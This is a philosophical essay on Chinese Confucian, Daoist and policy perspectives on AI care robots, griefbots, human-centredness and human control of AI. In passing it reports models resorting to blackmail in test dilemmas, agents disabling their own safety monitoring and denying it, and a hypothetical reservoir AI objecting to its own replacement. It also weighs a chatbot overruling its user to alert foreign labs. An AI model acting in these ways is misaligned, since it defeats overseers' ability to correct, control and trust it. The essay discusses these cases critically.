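Confucius complained that in his day being a good son meant only feeding one's parents. People feed their dogs and horses too, he said, and he asked what the difference was without respect (2.7). When another pupil asked about a child's duties, he said the difficult part was the expression on one's face.

Sun and Li (2025), in *The Realization and Limitations of “Filial Piety Ethics” in Robotic Caregiving*, apply these ideas to robots. Both teach in a school of Marxism, but here they use Confucian concepts. They pair "shallow", "deep" and "good" robotic care with supporting, pleasing and respecting one's parents. The pairing is convincing for support and fairly convincing for pleasure, but less so for respect, because a machine that speaks politely has not overcome any irritation. Sun and Li themselves call the emotional bond between human and robot illusory. They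 conclude that robots should help children fulfil their duties rather than take their place.

*Too perfect to be like a human* suggests that a robot may well be the better carer for an old person with dementia, because it can listen at an inhumanly slow pace. But the paper also argues that the robot's patience is unlike a son's, because the robot is never impatient.

A story in Mencius makes it harder to assign the chores to the robot and leave the relationship to the daughter. Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, always gave his father wine and meat. When he cleared the table, he asked who should have the leftovers, and if his father asked whether there was any left, he said yes. When Zengzi was old, his own son gave him the same food but cleared the table without asking and said there was nothing left, so that he could serve it again. Mencius says that the son fed only a mouth and a body, while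 Zengzi cared for his father's wishes. Zengzi used the chore of clearing the table to let his father go on being generous.

Elder gives the best Confucian argument in favour of robots. It starts from Nina, a character Draper and Sorell invented for discussion groups in 2014. Nina is seventy, has had a stroke, and shouts at her daughter, who has come to dread visiting. Nina's robot refuses to help until she says please. Many in the groups, especially older people, thought a machine should not correct her. Draper and Sorell defended the robot because they thought politeness would help Nina return to society.

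Elder prefers to ask what would protect the bond between mother and daughter. His example is Shun, a legendary king with abusive parents, who married without asking their permission. Mencius explains that giving up marriage would have made Shun bitter towards them. Elder infers that a good child sometimes has to limit what parents can demand in order to protect the relationship. A robot that takes on the work a daughter has come to resent could serve the same purpose.

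In the Hunan case, this reasoning supports having the robot lift and wash the father, especially if he would be ashamed to have his daughter wash him. The case for the robot is also stronger because an only child with a job and two sick parents may be unable to provide enough care without help. The evening chats are more doubtful. If they fill the hour when she used to call, they replace the contact the family still had while living apart.

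### Talking to the dead

Suppose the father dies and his daughter pays a company for a chatbot that imitates him, based on years of his messages. Chinese companies sell such services. At its annual meeting in March 2024, the AI company SenseTime showed its staff a speech by a digital likeness of its founder Tang Xiao'ou, who had died three months earlier.

The daughter knows that the chatbot is a program. It comforts her, and she can cancel whenever she likes. So it is hard to call the chatbot misaligned, and a liberal would probably not interfere with her choice to use it.

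Elder's *Conversation from Beyond the Grave?* (2020) draws on ancient Chinese debates about funerals, including the use of impersonators, to assess chatbots that imitate the dead. In the *Book of Rites*, Confucius says that treating the dead as simply dead would be inhumane, and treating them as living would be unwise. People therefore buried them with objects that looked right but didn't work, such as zithers that were strung but not tuned. Some ancient rites also included an impersonator, usually a grandson, who sat in the ancestor's place and accepted food and drink on the ancestor's behalf.

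Confucians can't object to every imitation of the dead, because their own rites had a grandson impersonate the dead man. But the grandson did this at a set time, among relatives who were all mourning the same man, and then went home. The SenseTime speech was at least a little like this, since it took place once and before people who had known Tang. A private chatbot that answers every night is closer to treating the dead as if they were still alive, as burying a tuned zither with them would be.

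Mourning also had an end. Xunzi observed that the "three years" finish in the twenty-fifth month, before grief is over, because people must at some point return to the living. In the *Analects* (1.11), a son who keeps to his father's ways for the same three years deserves to be called filial, which suggests that he may change them afterwards. If the daughter is still asking the chatbot ten years later whether to sell the house, she has not taken over from her father. Nor is she obeying him, since he never had an opinion about house prices in 2036 and the chatbot's answer was generated by a company's model.

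Some mourners may need longer than others, and Confucius did not stop Zai Wo from following his own schedule. The argument supports a chatbot that is plainly an imitation and that the family uses for a limited time, perhaps together.

### AI within graded love

Several Chinese philosophers would give AI a place in the Confucian order. Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre, collected work by a number of them in *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021). Song reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AI as a possible companion or friend.

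One contributor, Li Chenyang, argues from graded love. In Di Toro's summary, Li thinks Confucians can accept AI systems as moral agents more easily than others can, because they already allow for degrees of moral attainment. A Kantian has to decide whether a machine is a rational being and therefore an equal, while a Confucian can value it as a thing at first, treat it with more consideration if it develops, and still put people before it and parents before strangers. Another contributor, Yao Zhongqiu, also considers where AI belongs in graded love.

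Similarly, Tae Wan Kim proposes in Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?* that robots be assigned rites, meaning the obligations that go with a role, instead of rights. *Exploring AI impact on the physician–patient relationship* (2025) applies the five relationships to hospitals and concludes that AI should advise the doctor, who then deals with the patient.

These proposals assume that people's affections will follow the prescribed order. But closeness comes largely from time spent together, and an old man may see more of his robot than of his son. Bell suggests designing care robots to be ugly so that their users don't become attached to them. This might work, though people do grow fond of ugly dogs. It also seems unkind to the old man, who would have to look at the robot every day.

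Liu Jeeloo and others leave filial piety out of their lists of values for AI because it belongs to human families. The omission is sensible, but it removes what the *Analects* calls the root of *ren*. A machine might have all the Confucian virtues on the list without the family experience that was supposed to produce them.

### A heart for machines

Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who left the University of California for Beijing in 2020, uses the slogan "establishing a heart for machines" (*wei jiqi li xin*), in which *xin* means both heart and mind. The phrase adapts the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai, who wanted to "establish a heart for Heaven and Earth". Zhu heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which in January 2024 presented Tong Tong, a virtual girl whose abilities the institute compared to those of a three- or four-year-old child. In the demonstration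 she wiped up spilled milk without being told to. In Zhu's view, a machine should act on values of its own, such as a liking for tidiness, and not only on instructions.

Following Mencius, Li Chenyang would also give a "heart" to robots that care for people, but thinks rules like Xunzi's would suit many other machines. Di Toro objects that *xin* in Chinese thought is bodily as well as mental and cannot be separated from feeling. On this view, a system without a body or feelings could have only something that works like a heart in some respects. This may not matter much for Tong Tong, which can wipe up the spilled milk either way. It matters more for Mencius, who took people's alarm at seeing a child about to fall into a well as evidence of virtue because they do not choose to feel it.

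Other authors look to Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a philosopher who taught that knowledge and action are one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming* notes that this can mean there is no weakness of will, because people who seem to know what is right but fail to do it do not really know it. Lederman (2022), in *The Introspective Model of Genuine Knowledge in Wang Yangming*, gives a more exact account, in which someone has genuine knowledge only if they are free of a certain conflict among their beliefs. In this account, being free of that conflict also frees them from conflicting motives, which leads them to act virtuously.

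AI agents seem to show this gap between moral judgment and action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recalls that models from across the industry, not only Claude Opus 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail or other badly misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures a "judgment-action gap" by asking a model, as an observer, whether an act is wrong, and then making it the agent in the same situation. Some models do what they have just condemned, which in Wang Yangming's terms means that they never genuinely knew it was wrong.

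Xie (2026), in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, goes further and writes that Lederman built Wang's "genuine knowledge" into Anthropic's model Claude, and that Claude then did well on tests of agentic misalignment. There is little evidence for this. Xie cites Lederman's 2022 study of Wang, which came out before Anthropic had released Claude and is an interpretation of Wang's philosophy, not a record of how Anthropic trained the model.

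The diagnosis also comes without a remedy for machines. Wang told his students to clear away selfish desires by constant effort, but it is not obvious how an engineer should apply this advice. Dimitra Amarantidou, who teaches at Shandong University's institute for Confucian studies, acknowledged the difficulty more generally in Xinhua's *Scholars explore how Confucian wisdom illuminates challenges in AI age* (2026). She said that Confucius cannot tell anyone how to regulate AI agents that turn rogue, but he can help people ask what it means to be human.

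*Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026) applies Wang's doctrine to the users, which suits the doctrine better. Knowledge is incomplete if someone can show it only with an agent's help and cannot act on it alone. The students who did well at mathematics until they lost GPT-4 are an example. However, Wang was mostly interested in moral knowledge, and said that nobody knows filial piety without having practised it. This seems to count against the daughter with the robot. But Wang also said that a sincerely filial heart will find its own ways to keep parents warm in winter and cool in summer, and a robot could be one of them.

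### Whose Confucianism?

Confucian texts are old and varied enough to support many conclusions, as a recent dispute about robot companions shows. In 2024 the philosopher Fang Xudong defended such robots by appealing to the traditional idea of "wifely virtue", which Fang describes as gentleness, obedience and loyalty. Fang argues that a robot can be designed to have all three, and that its obedience oppresses nobody because it is a thing, so Confucians can escape the charge that they subordinate women.

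Qiu and Cheng (2025) collect replies to Fang in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?* Wang Pei finds Fang's view closer to individualism than to Confucianism, because the robot's owner is avoiding human relationships. Chen Ming objects that wifely virtue belonged to a family that raised children, and a robot can't bear children. Qiu and Cheng add that early Confucians asked husbands to respect their wives, and that the doctrine of wifely submission became strict only after the Han dynasty.

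But Qiu and Cheng are also selective in the passages they use. They explain a husband's respect for his wife by her part in continuing his family, and they treat the union of man and woman as part of the order of the cosmos. This account would make a childless marriage seem deficient, and a gay relationship even more so. Their better argument, which doesn't depend on these views of marriage, is that the owner of a robot companion has to believe both that it can love him and that it is an object to which he owes nothing. Because these beliefs contradict each other, someone who holds both is deceiving himself.

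Selective reading is a problem when an author treats a quotation as proof. It matters less for the argument about care, because readers can judge for themselves the reason given in the remark about dogs and horses.

The objection about hierarchy is more serious. Xie argues that Confucian virtues preserve a patriarchal order and that Confucian education prepares people for office. *The Trouble with Wang Yangming* quotes the historian William Theodore de Bary, who thought that even Wang, despite his trust in each person's innate knowledge, expected the traditional relationships to stay as they were. Confucians can point out that duties are mutual and that children should remonstrate. But the *Analects* (4.18) also says that children should remain respectful and not disobey if their parents ignore their advice, so remonstrance softens the hierarchy without removing it.

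Gender affects the argument that people grow morally by caring for their parents. Daughters and daughters-in-law have done much of the washing and feeding that Confucian men wrote about, and a woman who has nursed two parents-in-law may not welcome being told that a robot would deprive her of moral growth. If the argument is right, however, sons have missed the most practice. A consistent Confucian would want the robot to relieve the daughter-in-law, but would have the son do more of the care himself.

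### The Daoist critique

Daoists object to the high place that Confucians give to human beings. Xunzi ranked humans above animals, plants and the elements because humans have a sense of what is right and can form communities. He said this is why humans use oxen and horses and not the reverse. In Rošker's summary of his essay, Hans-Georg Moeller calls this ranking "human supremacy" and finds many stories against it in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. Moeller thinks the stories are meant to bring peace of mind more than to offer a rival doctrine.

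Confucius wanted the noble person to be better than a tool. One of these stories could be an answer to his saying about tools, since Zhuangzi preferred to be no use at all. In the story, a carpenter walks past an enormous oak because its wood is useless. That night the tree appears in his dream and asks what business one thing has judging another. It has lived so long only because nobody could use it.

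Song, by contrast, would reject this charge against Confucianism, which places humans between heaven and earth and expects them to respect both. Both Moeller and Song have good textual support. Xunzi ranks humans above other creatures, but Mencius asks people to care for things as well as people, so Confucians need not think that only humans matter.

Li Chenyang takes the Daoist side of this question, expecting AI to show that human beings are less special than they thought, and thinks they may end up merging with it. Robin R. Wang's *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026) uses another Daoist classic, the *Daodejing*, to argue that people are still distinctive because they can hesitate, hold back an explanation and leave a meaning open, while a machine cannot choose to dim itself in this way. The contrast is doubtful now that language models often decline to answer or say they are unsure,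 although Wang could reply that being trained to do this is not the same as choosing to.

Confucians and Daoists are closer on self-cultivation than their disputes suggest. Xie's Daoist learner may use AI as an aid but cannot hand the inner work over to it. Daoists differ from Confucians about where that work takes place, since they think a hermit can do it on a mountain. In the *Zhuangzi*, Zhuangzi sings and drums on a tub after his wife dies, having reflected that her death is one more change like the turn of the seasons. Someone who saw death this way would not need the chatbot or the twenty-five months of mourning.

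### Virtue and care in Western ethics

Western philosophers have made several of these points without drawing on Confucius. Aristotle also thought that people become just by doing just things. Vallor argued in 2011 that the debate about care robots had looked mainly at patients and neglected what caring does for carers. Care ethics, which feminist philosophers developed from the 1980s, likewise starts from dependence and particular relationships. Elder notes that scholars have argued since the 1990s over how compatible care ethics is with Confucianism, but takes no side.

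The overlap strengthens the argument, because people who reject Confucian roles can still accept most of it. It also means that the worry about satisfied users is not uniquely Chinese. Confucians mostly add ideas about what people owe their parents and the dead. In 1979 the American philosopher Jane English argued that grown children owe their parents nothing for past sacrifices, and that any duties come from the friendship between them. On that view, the woman in Shenzhen does no wrong if she and her father have drifted apart and the robot looks after him well. Confucius would still send her home to Hunan. A care ethicist might send her too, because her father needs company, but would find it harder to explain what she owes him once he is dead and needs nothing.

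## Human-centredness in philosophy and in official policy

Chinese officials also want AI to serve human beings, which they usually express as *yi ren wei ben*, literally "taking human beings as the root". English translations make it hard to tell which human beings they mean. Xi Jinping used the phrase when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), translates it as "people-centered". In November, in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026), he asked business leaders to follow "a people-centered development philosophy". There, "people-centered" is the standard English translation of a different phrase, *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, "taking the people as the centre". Western governments and companies promote "human-centred AI", and philosophers in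 China and elsewhere criticise "anthropocentrism".

### Four ideas with similar names

| Idea | Who the human is | Usual contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centredness (*yi ren wei ben*) | Human beings in general, from one person to all humankind | Machines, output, technology for its own sake |
| People-centred (*yi renmin wei zhongxin*) | The people as a collective, with the Party as their representative | Capital |
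| Anthropocentrism (*renlei zhongxin zhuyi*) | The human species | Animals and the rest of nature, and now perhaps machines |
| Western "human-centred AI" | The individual who uses a system or whom it affects | Automation that ignores or replaces people |

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that decides which patients see a doctor first. Someone who favours human-centred AI in the Western sense would ask whether patients can understand and contest the decision. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, is intended to promote "human-centric" AI and connects this with fundamental rights, which belong to individuals. A Party official who thinks in terms of the people might ask whether poor counties will get the system too, or only hospitals that are profitable for the supplier. Someone guided by *yi ren wei ben* would ask whether the staff still treat patients as the purpose of the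 hospital, or have begun to work for the system's targets. A critic of anthropocentrism might ask how cooling the data centre affects the river that supplies the water.

A person can accept human-centredness and reject anthropocentrism. A nurse who believes that a hospital exists for its patients can still think it wrong to hurt the hospital's cat.

### From the *Guanzi* to the Party constitution

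The phrase *yi ren wei ben* appears in the *Guanzi*, a collection of political writings named after Guan Zhong, a minister of the seventh century BCE. Most of the collection was written several centuries after him. The *Guanzi* says that a ruler who wants to lead the other states has to start with people as the root, because the state is secure when the root is in order. People matter here partly as the foundation of the ruler's power. The *Book of Documents* also calls the people the root of the state. Mencius went further and ranked the people above the altars of the state, and the altars above the ruler.

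Scholars call this tradition *minben*, "the people as root". The distinction between *ren*, human beings, and *min*, the common people, is not always reliable in old texts. Tang-dynasty writers avoided the character *min* because it was in the personal name of Emperor Taizong, and often wrote *ren* instead.

The Party's Central Committee adopted *yi ren wei ben* in October 2003, under Hu Jintao. The SARS epidemic that spring had shown that years of fast growth had done little for rural health care, and the Committee wanted balanced, sustainable development rather than growth for its own sake. In 2007 the Party congress made the phrase the "core" of Hu's Scientific Outlook on Development and wrote that doctrine into the Party constitution.

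Party leaders did not, by adopting *yi ren wei ben*, accept the humanism that Hu Qiaomu had rejected in 1984 as an explanation of history. Hu Jintao explained in 2004 that the phrase meant aiming at people's all-round development and starting from the fundamental interests of the masses. The "human" in the phrase therefore already meant something close to "the people". Under Xi, the Central Committee made this explicit in 2015 when it adopted the people-centred formula.

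*Renmin*, "the people", is a political term. In 1957 Mao Zedong wrote that its membership changes from one period to the next, and that at that time it included everyone who supported building socialism. So a person could be a citizen without belonging to the people. Foreigners don't belong to China's *renmin* either, which may be why Chinese leaders use *ren* when they address the world about AI.

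### Humankind, the public and the user

Most of the official texts on AI name humankind as the beneficiary. *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written by the government-appointed experts of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, sets the goal "to promote the well-being of humankind". The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on all countries to "uphold a people-centered approach in developing AI", where the Chinese text has *yi ren wei ben*. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) drops "people-centered" and promotes AI "for good and in service of humanity".

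The two Foreign Ministry documents treat states as the representatives of humankind. Both call for respect for national sovereignty, and the Initiative tells companies that supply AI abroad to strictly obey each country's laws. The Initiative therefore gives a foreign supplier no reason to side with citizens who are harmed by their own government's laws.

The translations also differ on rights. According to the English version of the 2019 principles, AI development must respect "human rights". In the Chinese version, however, the National Governance Committee wrote *renlei quanyi*, "the rights and interests of humankind", and the Foreign Ministry translated the same words more literally in 2023. A human right belongs to each person, so one prisoner can invoke it against everyone else. The rights and interests of humankind could belong to the species as a whole, and it is not clear that one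 person could invoke them against anybody. (Both English versions also make "social security" a condition of AI development, by which they mean the safety of society rather than pensions.)

The same committee was more explicit about individuals in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The third article of the Chinese text begins with *yi ren wei ben* and calls for respect for human rights (*renquan*) and "the fundamental interests of humankind". In the next sentence, the committee tells everyone who works with AI to put the public interest first. Later clauses protect personal data, require alternatives for vulnerable people whom an AI service does not suit, and forbid officials to infringe anyone's lawful rights by misusing their power over AI. The article covers the user, the public and humankind, but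 the committee did not explain what to do when their interests conflict.

### Who keeps control

The 2021 norms explain human control through a list of choices. People may decide whether to accept an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time, and stop an AI system at any time. The list ends by requiring that AI always remain under human control. The list's grammatical subject is *renlei*, "humankind", although only an individual can make a choice such as leaving an interaction.

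Xi repeated the final clause word for word in Shanghai in July 2026. But in his speech it follows a list of measures a government can take, including laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, whereas the committee had described what a user can do. A dangerous system probably needs both kinds of control, since one user who quits does not stop a model running on thousands of servers. Xi described AI as "a trusted tool for humanity" and called for better measures against loss of control. Yet he also asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, an ability Yuan would not grant them.

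TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has moved towards the second kind of control. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) began from "a people-centered approach". The committee issued version 2.0 in September 2025, and *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) sums up its aim as "human-centered and beneficial AI". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that an appendix requires control systems at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority", and that the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In a commentary reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, all of which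 are collective goods.

Framework 2.0 also covers harm that an obedient AI assistant could do to a user such as a schoolteacher. TC260 warns that reliance on AI could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity", and that people may become emotionally dependent on systems that imitate human company. Premier Li Qiang made a related point at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026), he said technology should widen people's abilities and choices and serve their all-round development, rather than "make humans subordinate to technology". This is close to the Marxist idea of alienation, although Li did not use the word. Both warnings contrast people with machines and do not mention capital.

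### Which texts bind anyone

Very little of this is law. The 2021 norms specify no method of enforcement and no punishments, according to the introduction to their English translation. The 2019 principles, the Initiative and the action plan are also statements of principle, and a leader's speech guides officials, but users cannot rely on it in court. Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as non-binding too, but expect China to turn it into standards and rules faster than the United States would. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

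Ethics review has more force. General measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require an extra review by outside experts for some AI projects, including highly autonomous decision systems in areas where safety or health is at risk. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) and ten other bodies published draft measures specifically for AI. According to *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025) by Zhu Yue, who teaches law at Tongji University, the draft would make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for the ethics of their own AI work, and those that can would be expected to set up an ethics committee. Reviewers would check for fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and qualified staff, but none of these criteria requires them to consider whether people will keep their own judgement.

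Zhu contrasts the draft with the European AI Act, which refers to ethical principles for human-centric AI but does not require an ethics review, because the law takes precedence. Zhu would also like to extend ethical norms to individual users, gently at first, citing people who become addicted to AI or use it to "revive" the dead. Such norms would protect users partly from their own wishes, which is hard to reconcile with the Western version of human-centredness.

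Chinese officials state human-centredness more often than any other AI principle, but Sheehan and Singer say the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content.

### What AI should not do

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei of Dalian University of Technology give *yi ren wei ben* a fuller philosophical meaning in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development* (2026). They define it as starting from the fundamental interests of humankind and protecting people's harmony of body and mind, their dignity and their all-round development. They pair it with "following nature", which means respecting both natural laws and people's own nature. Their main claim is that AI should not do everything it can do.

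Wang and Zhang test this on a story from the *Zhuangzi* about Cook Ding, who carves an ox so skilfully that his blade never gets blunt. Suppose someone invented a smart knife that could see through the animal and cut it up better than he does. Wang and Zhang object that the knife would be expensive to make and repair, that farmers would have to send their oxen long distances to a central slaughterhouse, and that the cook would lose work that is good for him. In the story, the cook says he cares about the Way (*dao*), which goes beyond skill. Wang and Zhang distinguish a small Way, which concerns only the worker, the tool and the material, from a great Way that includes society, nature, morality and health. The knife might satisfy the first but not the second. They also ask whether a farmer who only presses buttons is still a farmer, and whether he will now have to go to a gym for exercise.

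If the knife became cheap and clean, only the point about the cook's own good would remain. That point is reasonable for Cook Ding, but most people who cut up cattle for a living work on a fast, cold production line and might be glad of the knife. Wang and Zhang accept that machines should take over work that damages health. They object to a life without any labour, which they think would alienate people from their essence and leave them unable to fix the automated world if it went wrong.

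They also say that AI should not weaken people's natural capacities beyond recovery, and they point to children who stare at screens and need glasses early. Nor should it enrich a few people while harming others, or break the chain by which one generation teaches the next. In an example they borrow from the American philosopher Carl Mitcham, a child who practises calligraphy seems to hold an ancestor's hand, but it is unclear whose hand the child would hold if the brush wrote by itself.

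Wang and Zhang want experts to assess new lines of AI research in advance and stop some of them. They also want designers to build in limits, such as timed breaks for young people who read on screens, and to provide special help for those who can't keep up with new technology. They see a sign of trouble when a maker earns obvious profits from an AI product that brings users no real convenience, while repeatedly asking them for personal data and promises not to sue.

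Their rule for banning inventions is less helpful. They would ban any that harms people's nature, violates dignity and has bad effects on society and the natural world. If an invention must do all of these to be banned, the rule would ban very little, but if any one is enough, it would have banned the car.

They also think AI cannot come to rule people, because it imitates only part of the left half of the brain and the slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2. This argument is the weakest part of the paper, because Kahneman's two systems do not correspond to the two halves of the brain, and the fast pattern recognition of a neural network is arguably more like his System 1. Their main claim doesn't depend on this argument, and that claim becomes more important as AI becomes more capable.

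### The duck farmer's question

A duck farmer in Jiangxi finds forty of his birds dead, and two of his workers have a fever. He asks a chatbot what the illness might be and how to protect the workers. He also asks it to keep this secret, because officials would cull the whole flock.

The farmer wants a full answer and no report, but the state defines the public interest differently. Chinese law requires anyone who suspects an animal epidemic to report it to the local agricultural authorities at once, and allows only agricultural authorities to publish news of one. A chatbot that followed the state's definition would press him to report and perhaps pass on his message itself. If a neighbour then asked whether it was safe to buy his ducks, it would refer her to official notices, even if none had been published yet. Humankind benefits from learning about a new influenza virus as early as possible,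 so a chatbot that served humankind might warn the neighbour and send the details to laboratories abroad.

The 2021 norms support the farmer's privacy, the public interest and the interests of humankind. They put the public interest first, so reporting takes priority over the farmer's privacy. A Western "human-centred" chatbot would probably urge him to report too, because many Western countries also require such reports and respect for a user's choices usually doesn't extend to choices that endanger others.

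The public interest as the state defines it can vary between offices and from month to month. In December 2019 the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in Wuhan about a new pneumonia, and in January local police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. In March 2020 central government investigators found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it. A chatbot that had repeated the police's position in January would have failed the public by the state's own standard in March.

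But it would also be risky to let the chatbot act for humankind, because humankind as a whole has no way to correct it. If the chatbot wrote to a foreign laboratory without anyone's permission, it might save many lives, but it would also have overruled its user, its company and the government because of its own view of what humankind needs. The requirement of human control is supposed to prevent AI systems from overruling people in this way.

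The best response is probably for the chatbot to tell the farmer plainly what the signs could mean, help him protect his workers and urge him to report. It should also tell the neighbour honestly how to recognise and avoid a sick bird. It should let people decide whether to raise an alarm, because they can judge better if they have not been misled. This treats both the farmer and the neighbour as subjects. Human-centredness supports this response only if "human" includes each of them as an individual, and the official texts do not settle whether it does.

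### Too much humanity, or too much state?

Some philosophers think that the principle is too narrow because it favours humans. Sun and Wang, for example, would rather treat humans and AI as two subjects. Animals provide a stronger objection, because it is much clearer that a pig can suffer than that a chatbot can. In Ezhou, Hubei province, a company keeps pigs in a 26-storey building, where technicians watch them through cameras and machines deliver the feed. The building supplies people with pork, so there would be little wrong with it if the only test were whether technology serves human beings.

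The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), an early Chinese document whose lead drafter was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, use a broader formula, saying that AI should always be "beneficial to society and nature". Wang and Zhang's "following nature" could also be a reason to condemn the pig farm. However, they mostly explain it in terms of harm to people or harmony between people and their surroundings, so it is not clear that the pigs would count for their own sake. In reply, defenders of human-centredness can make human beings the purpose of technology and still limit what people may do to other creatures, as long as they state those limits separately.

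Others object that the principle lets rulers speak for everybody. The historian Liu Zehua of Nankai University argued that the *minben* tradition supported monarchy and had never been a step towards democracy, because the ruler both cared for the people and decided what was good for them. The *Guanzi* supports this view fairly well, since its advice to treat the people as the root is meant for a ruler who wants to lead the other states. Mencius fits it less well, though even he gave the people no regular means of removing a bad king.

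The same worry arises about human control of AI. Sheehan and Singer write that Chinese leaders fear AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". If human control means Party control, a model that refused an official's order to track down a peaceful petitioner would be out of human control, even if everyone else was glad that it refused. The Party answers that it represents the fundamental interests of the great majority. Its critics doubt that an organisation can do so reliably when the majority cannot dismiss it.

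The Western version has risks too. A company that treats time spent in its app as a measure of satisfaction is also speaking for its users, who did not elect its managers either. Users can usually leave, but that does little for someone whose bank or hospital uses the same system. The 2021 norms also give people the right to quit, and they prohibit officials from misusing their power but set no penalty for those who do.

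Wang and Zhang point out that no single body judges whether an AI system's values are right, and that countries and companies understand the task differently. They want representatives of the people affected to help supervise AI. They also observe that public participation usually stops where the technology becomes too specialised and opaque. They do not say who would choose the representatives.

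## Control: mastery, coexistence or limits built into AI

Suppose an AI system has run the reservoirs above a river city for six years, and has run them better than the engineers did before. The water authority now wants to replace it with a newer system. The old system objects that the new one has never handled a flood like the one four summers ago, and it may be right. Should the engineers switch it off anyway, negotiate with it, or should its makers have built it to stop working before such a dispute could arise?

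Chinese philosophers have defended all three approaches to very capable AI. Many Marxists want mastery, in which AI stays a tool and people govern what they have made. Xia wants humans and machines with different values to live together in "value symbiosis". Sun and Wang would treat both humans and AI as subjects, but would limit the AI's lifetime, capability, resources and influence.

### Keeping a tool a tool

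*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* argues that the ultimate question about technology has always been how people can harness the powers they have created to widen human freedom, not whether machines can become moral subjects. On this view, the reservoir system's objection is information, much like a gauge reading, and the engineers should look into it before they decide.

Liu Fangxi supports this with a theory of three "brains". A person's own brain produces thoughts automatically. Writing and other symbols form a social brain, which holds what many people know but can't think by itself. A computer is a social brain that runs by itself. In Liu's terms, the reservoir system's skill is the skill of generations of hydrologists. That may be so, but a system can still be hard to stop even if its skill comes from people.

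The *Qiushi* commentary uses classical language to argue for human mastery of AI. The *Book of Changes* distinguishes the Way (*dao*) from the implement (*qi*, the word Confucius used for a vessel), and the commentary argues that the Way must govern the implement and never the reverse. Its title is a call to let technology remain a tool forever. That call would be unnecessary if AI were a tool by nature, so it makes more sense as a norm that people should keep AI in the position of a tool, whatever it might otherwise become.

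The norm that people should control AI is easier to defend than the description of AI as a tool. Someone who agrees with Yang Qingfeng that superintelligence would be a new agent can still want people to be able to stop it. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. These incidents make AI look less like a tool, but they are also a good reason to want control over it.

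If an AI system became a being for which life could go well or badly, however, keeping it as a tool forever would be slavery. Most defenders of mastery avoid this objection by denying that AI could become such a being. It would be safer to hold that nobody should build one.

Authors who favour human-machine symbiosis can still want people to stay in charge, as Xiang, Wang Yaqi, and Luo and Li all do. Xiang (2026), in *Toward a New Form of Spiritual Civilization Of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, describes humans and machines agreeing, feeling, creating and evaluating together. But he also warns of a "reversal of sovereignty" as people come to depend on machines and machines intervene in their thinking, and he wants human-centred values and institutions to prevent it. Wang Yaqi describes a human-machine symbiont but still regards AI as an artefact. Luo and Li want an ethics that goes beyond anthropocentrism,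 yet they call for "controllable" AI. Xia's proposal is more radical than these three.

### Why Xia wants machines with needs

Xia blames today's alignment failures on machines' lack of intelligence. He argues that written rules, labelled examples and human feedback all fail to make up for it because they run into the "common-sense problem". He takes this idea from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and long-standing critic of AI.

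Part of the problem is how a machine could acquire common sense. Much of common sense is unwritten skill, such as knowing how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. A nurse turning a patient in bed shows patience in how she moves, and she adjusts when he winces. Xia finds it hard to imagine teaching this to a machine without a body.

A machine also has to know which pieces of common sense matter at a given moment. Xia retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot sent to fetch a spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so the robot pulls out both, and the bomb explodes. Its makers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working out whether moving the wagon will change the colour of the room. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant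 ones, but it has so many to sort that the bomb destroys it too.

Dreyfus thought that people avoid this trap because they have bodies with needs. A hungry person notices the bread and ignores the wallpaper. Xia therefore recommends *embodied* AI, in which intelligence develops from a body's interactions with its surroundings. He also draws on the *enactive* AI of the cognitive scientists Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke. They hold that value begins with the fragility of life. A bacterium must keep feeding and repairing itself or die, so some things are good for it and others bad. A machine would likewise have to maintain itself, and be at risk of failing, before anything could matter to it.

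Such a machine would develop its own values from the bottom up. Nobody could simply write values into it, and feedback alone would not shape them. If those values were hostile, the danger would be more like competition between species than a fault in a tool. Xia concludes that the alignment problem would then disappear, leaving the problem of how to share a world with the machine.

Yuan and Xia agree that needs matter a great deal, but Yuan treats AI's lack of them as the reason it will never rule people, while Xia treats it as a defect for engineers to fix.

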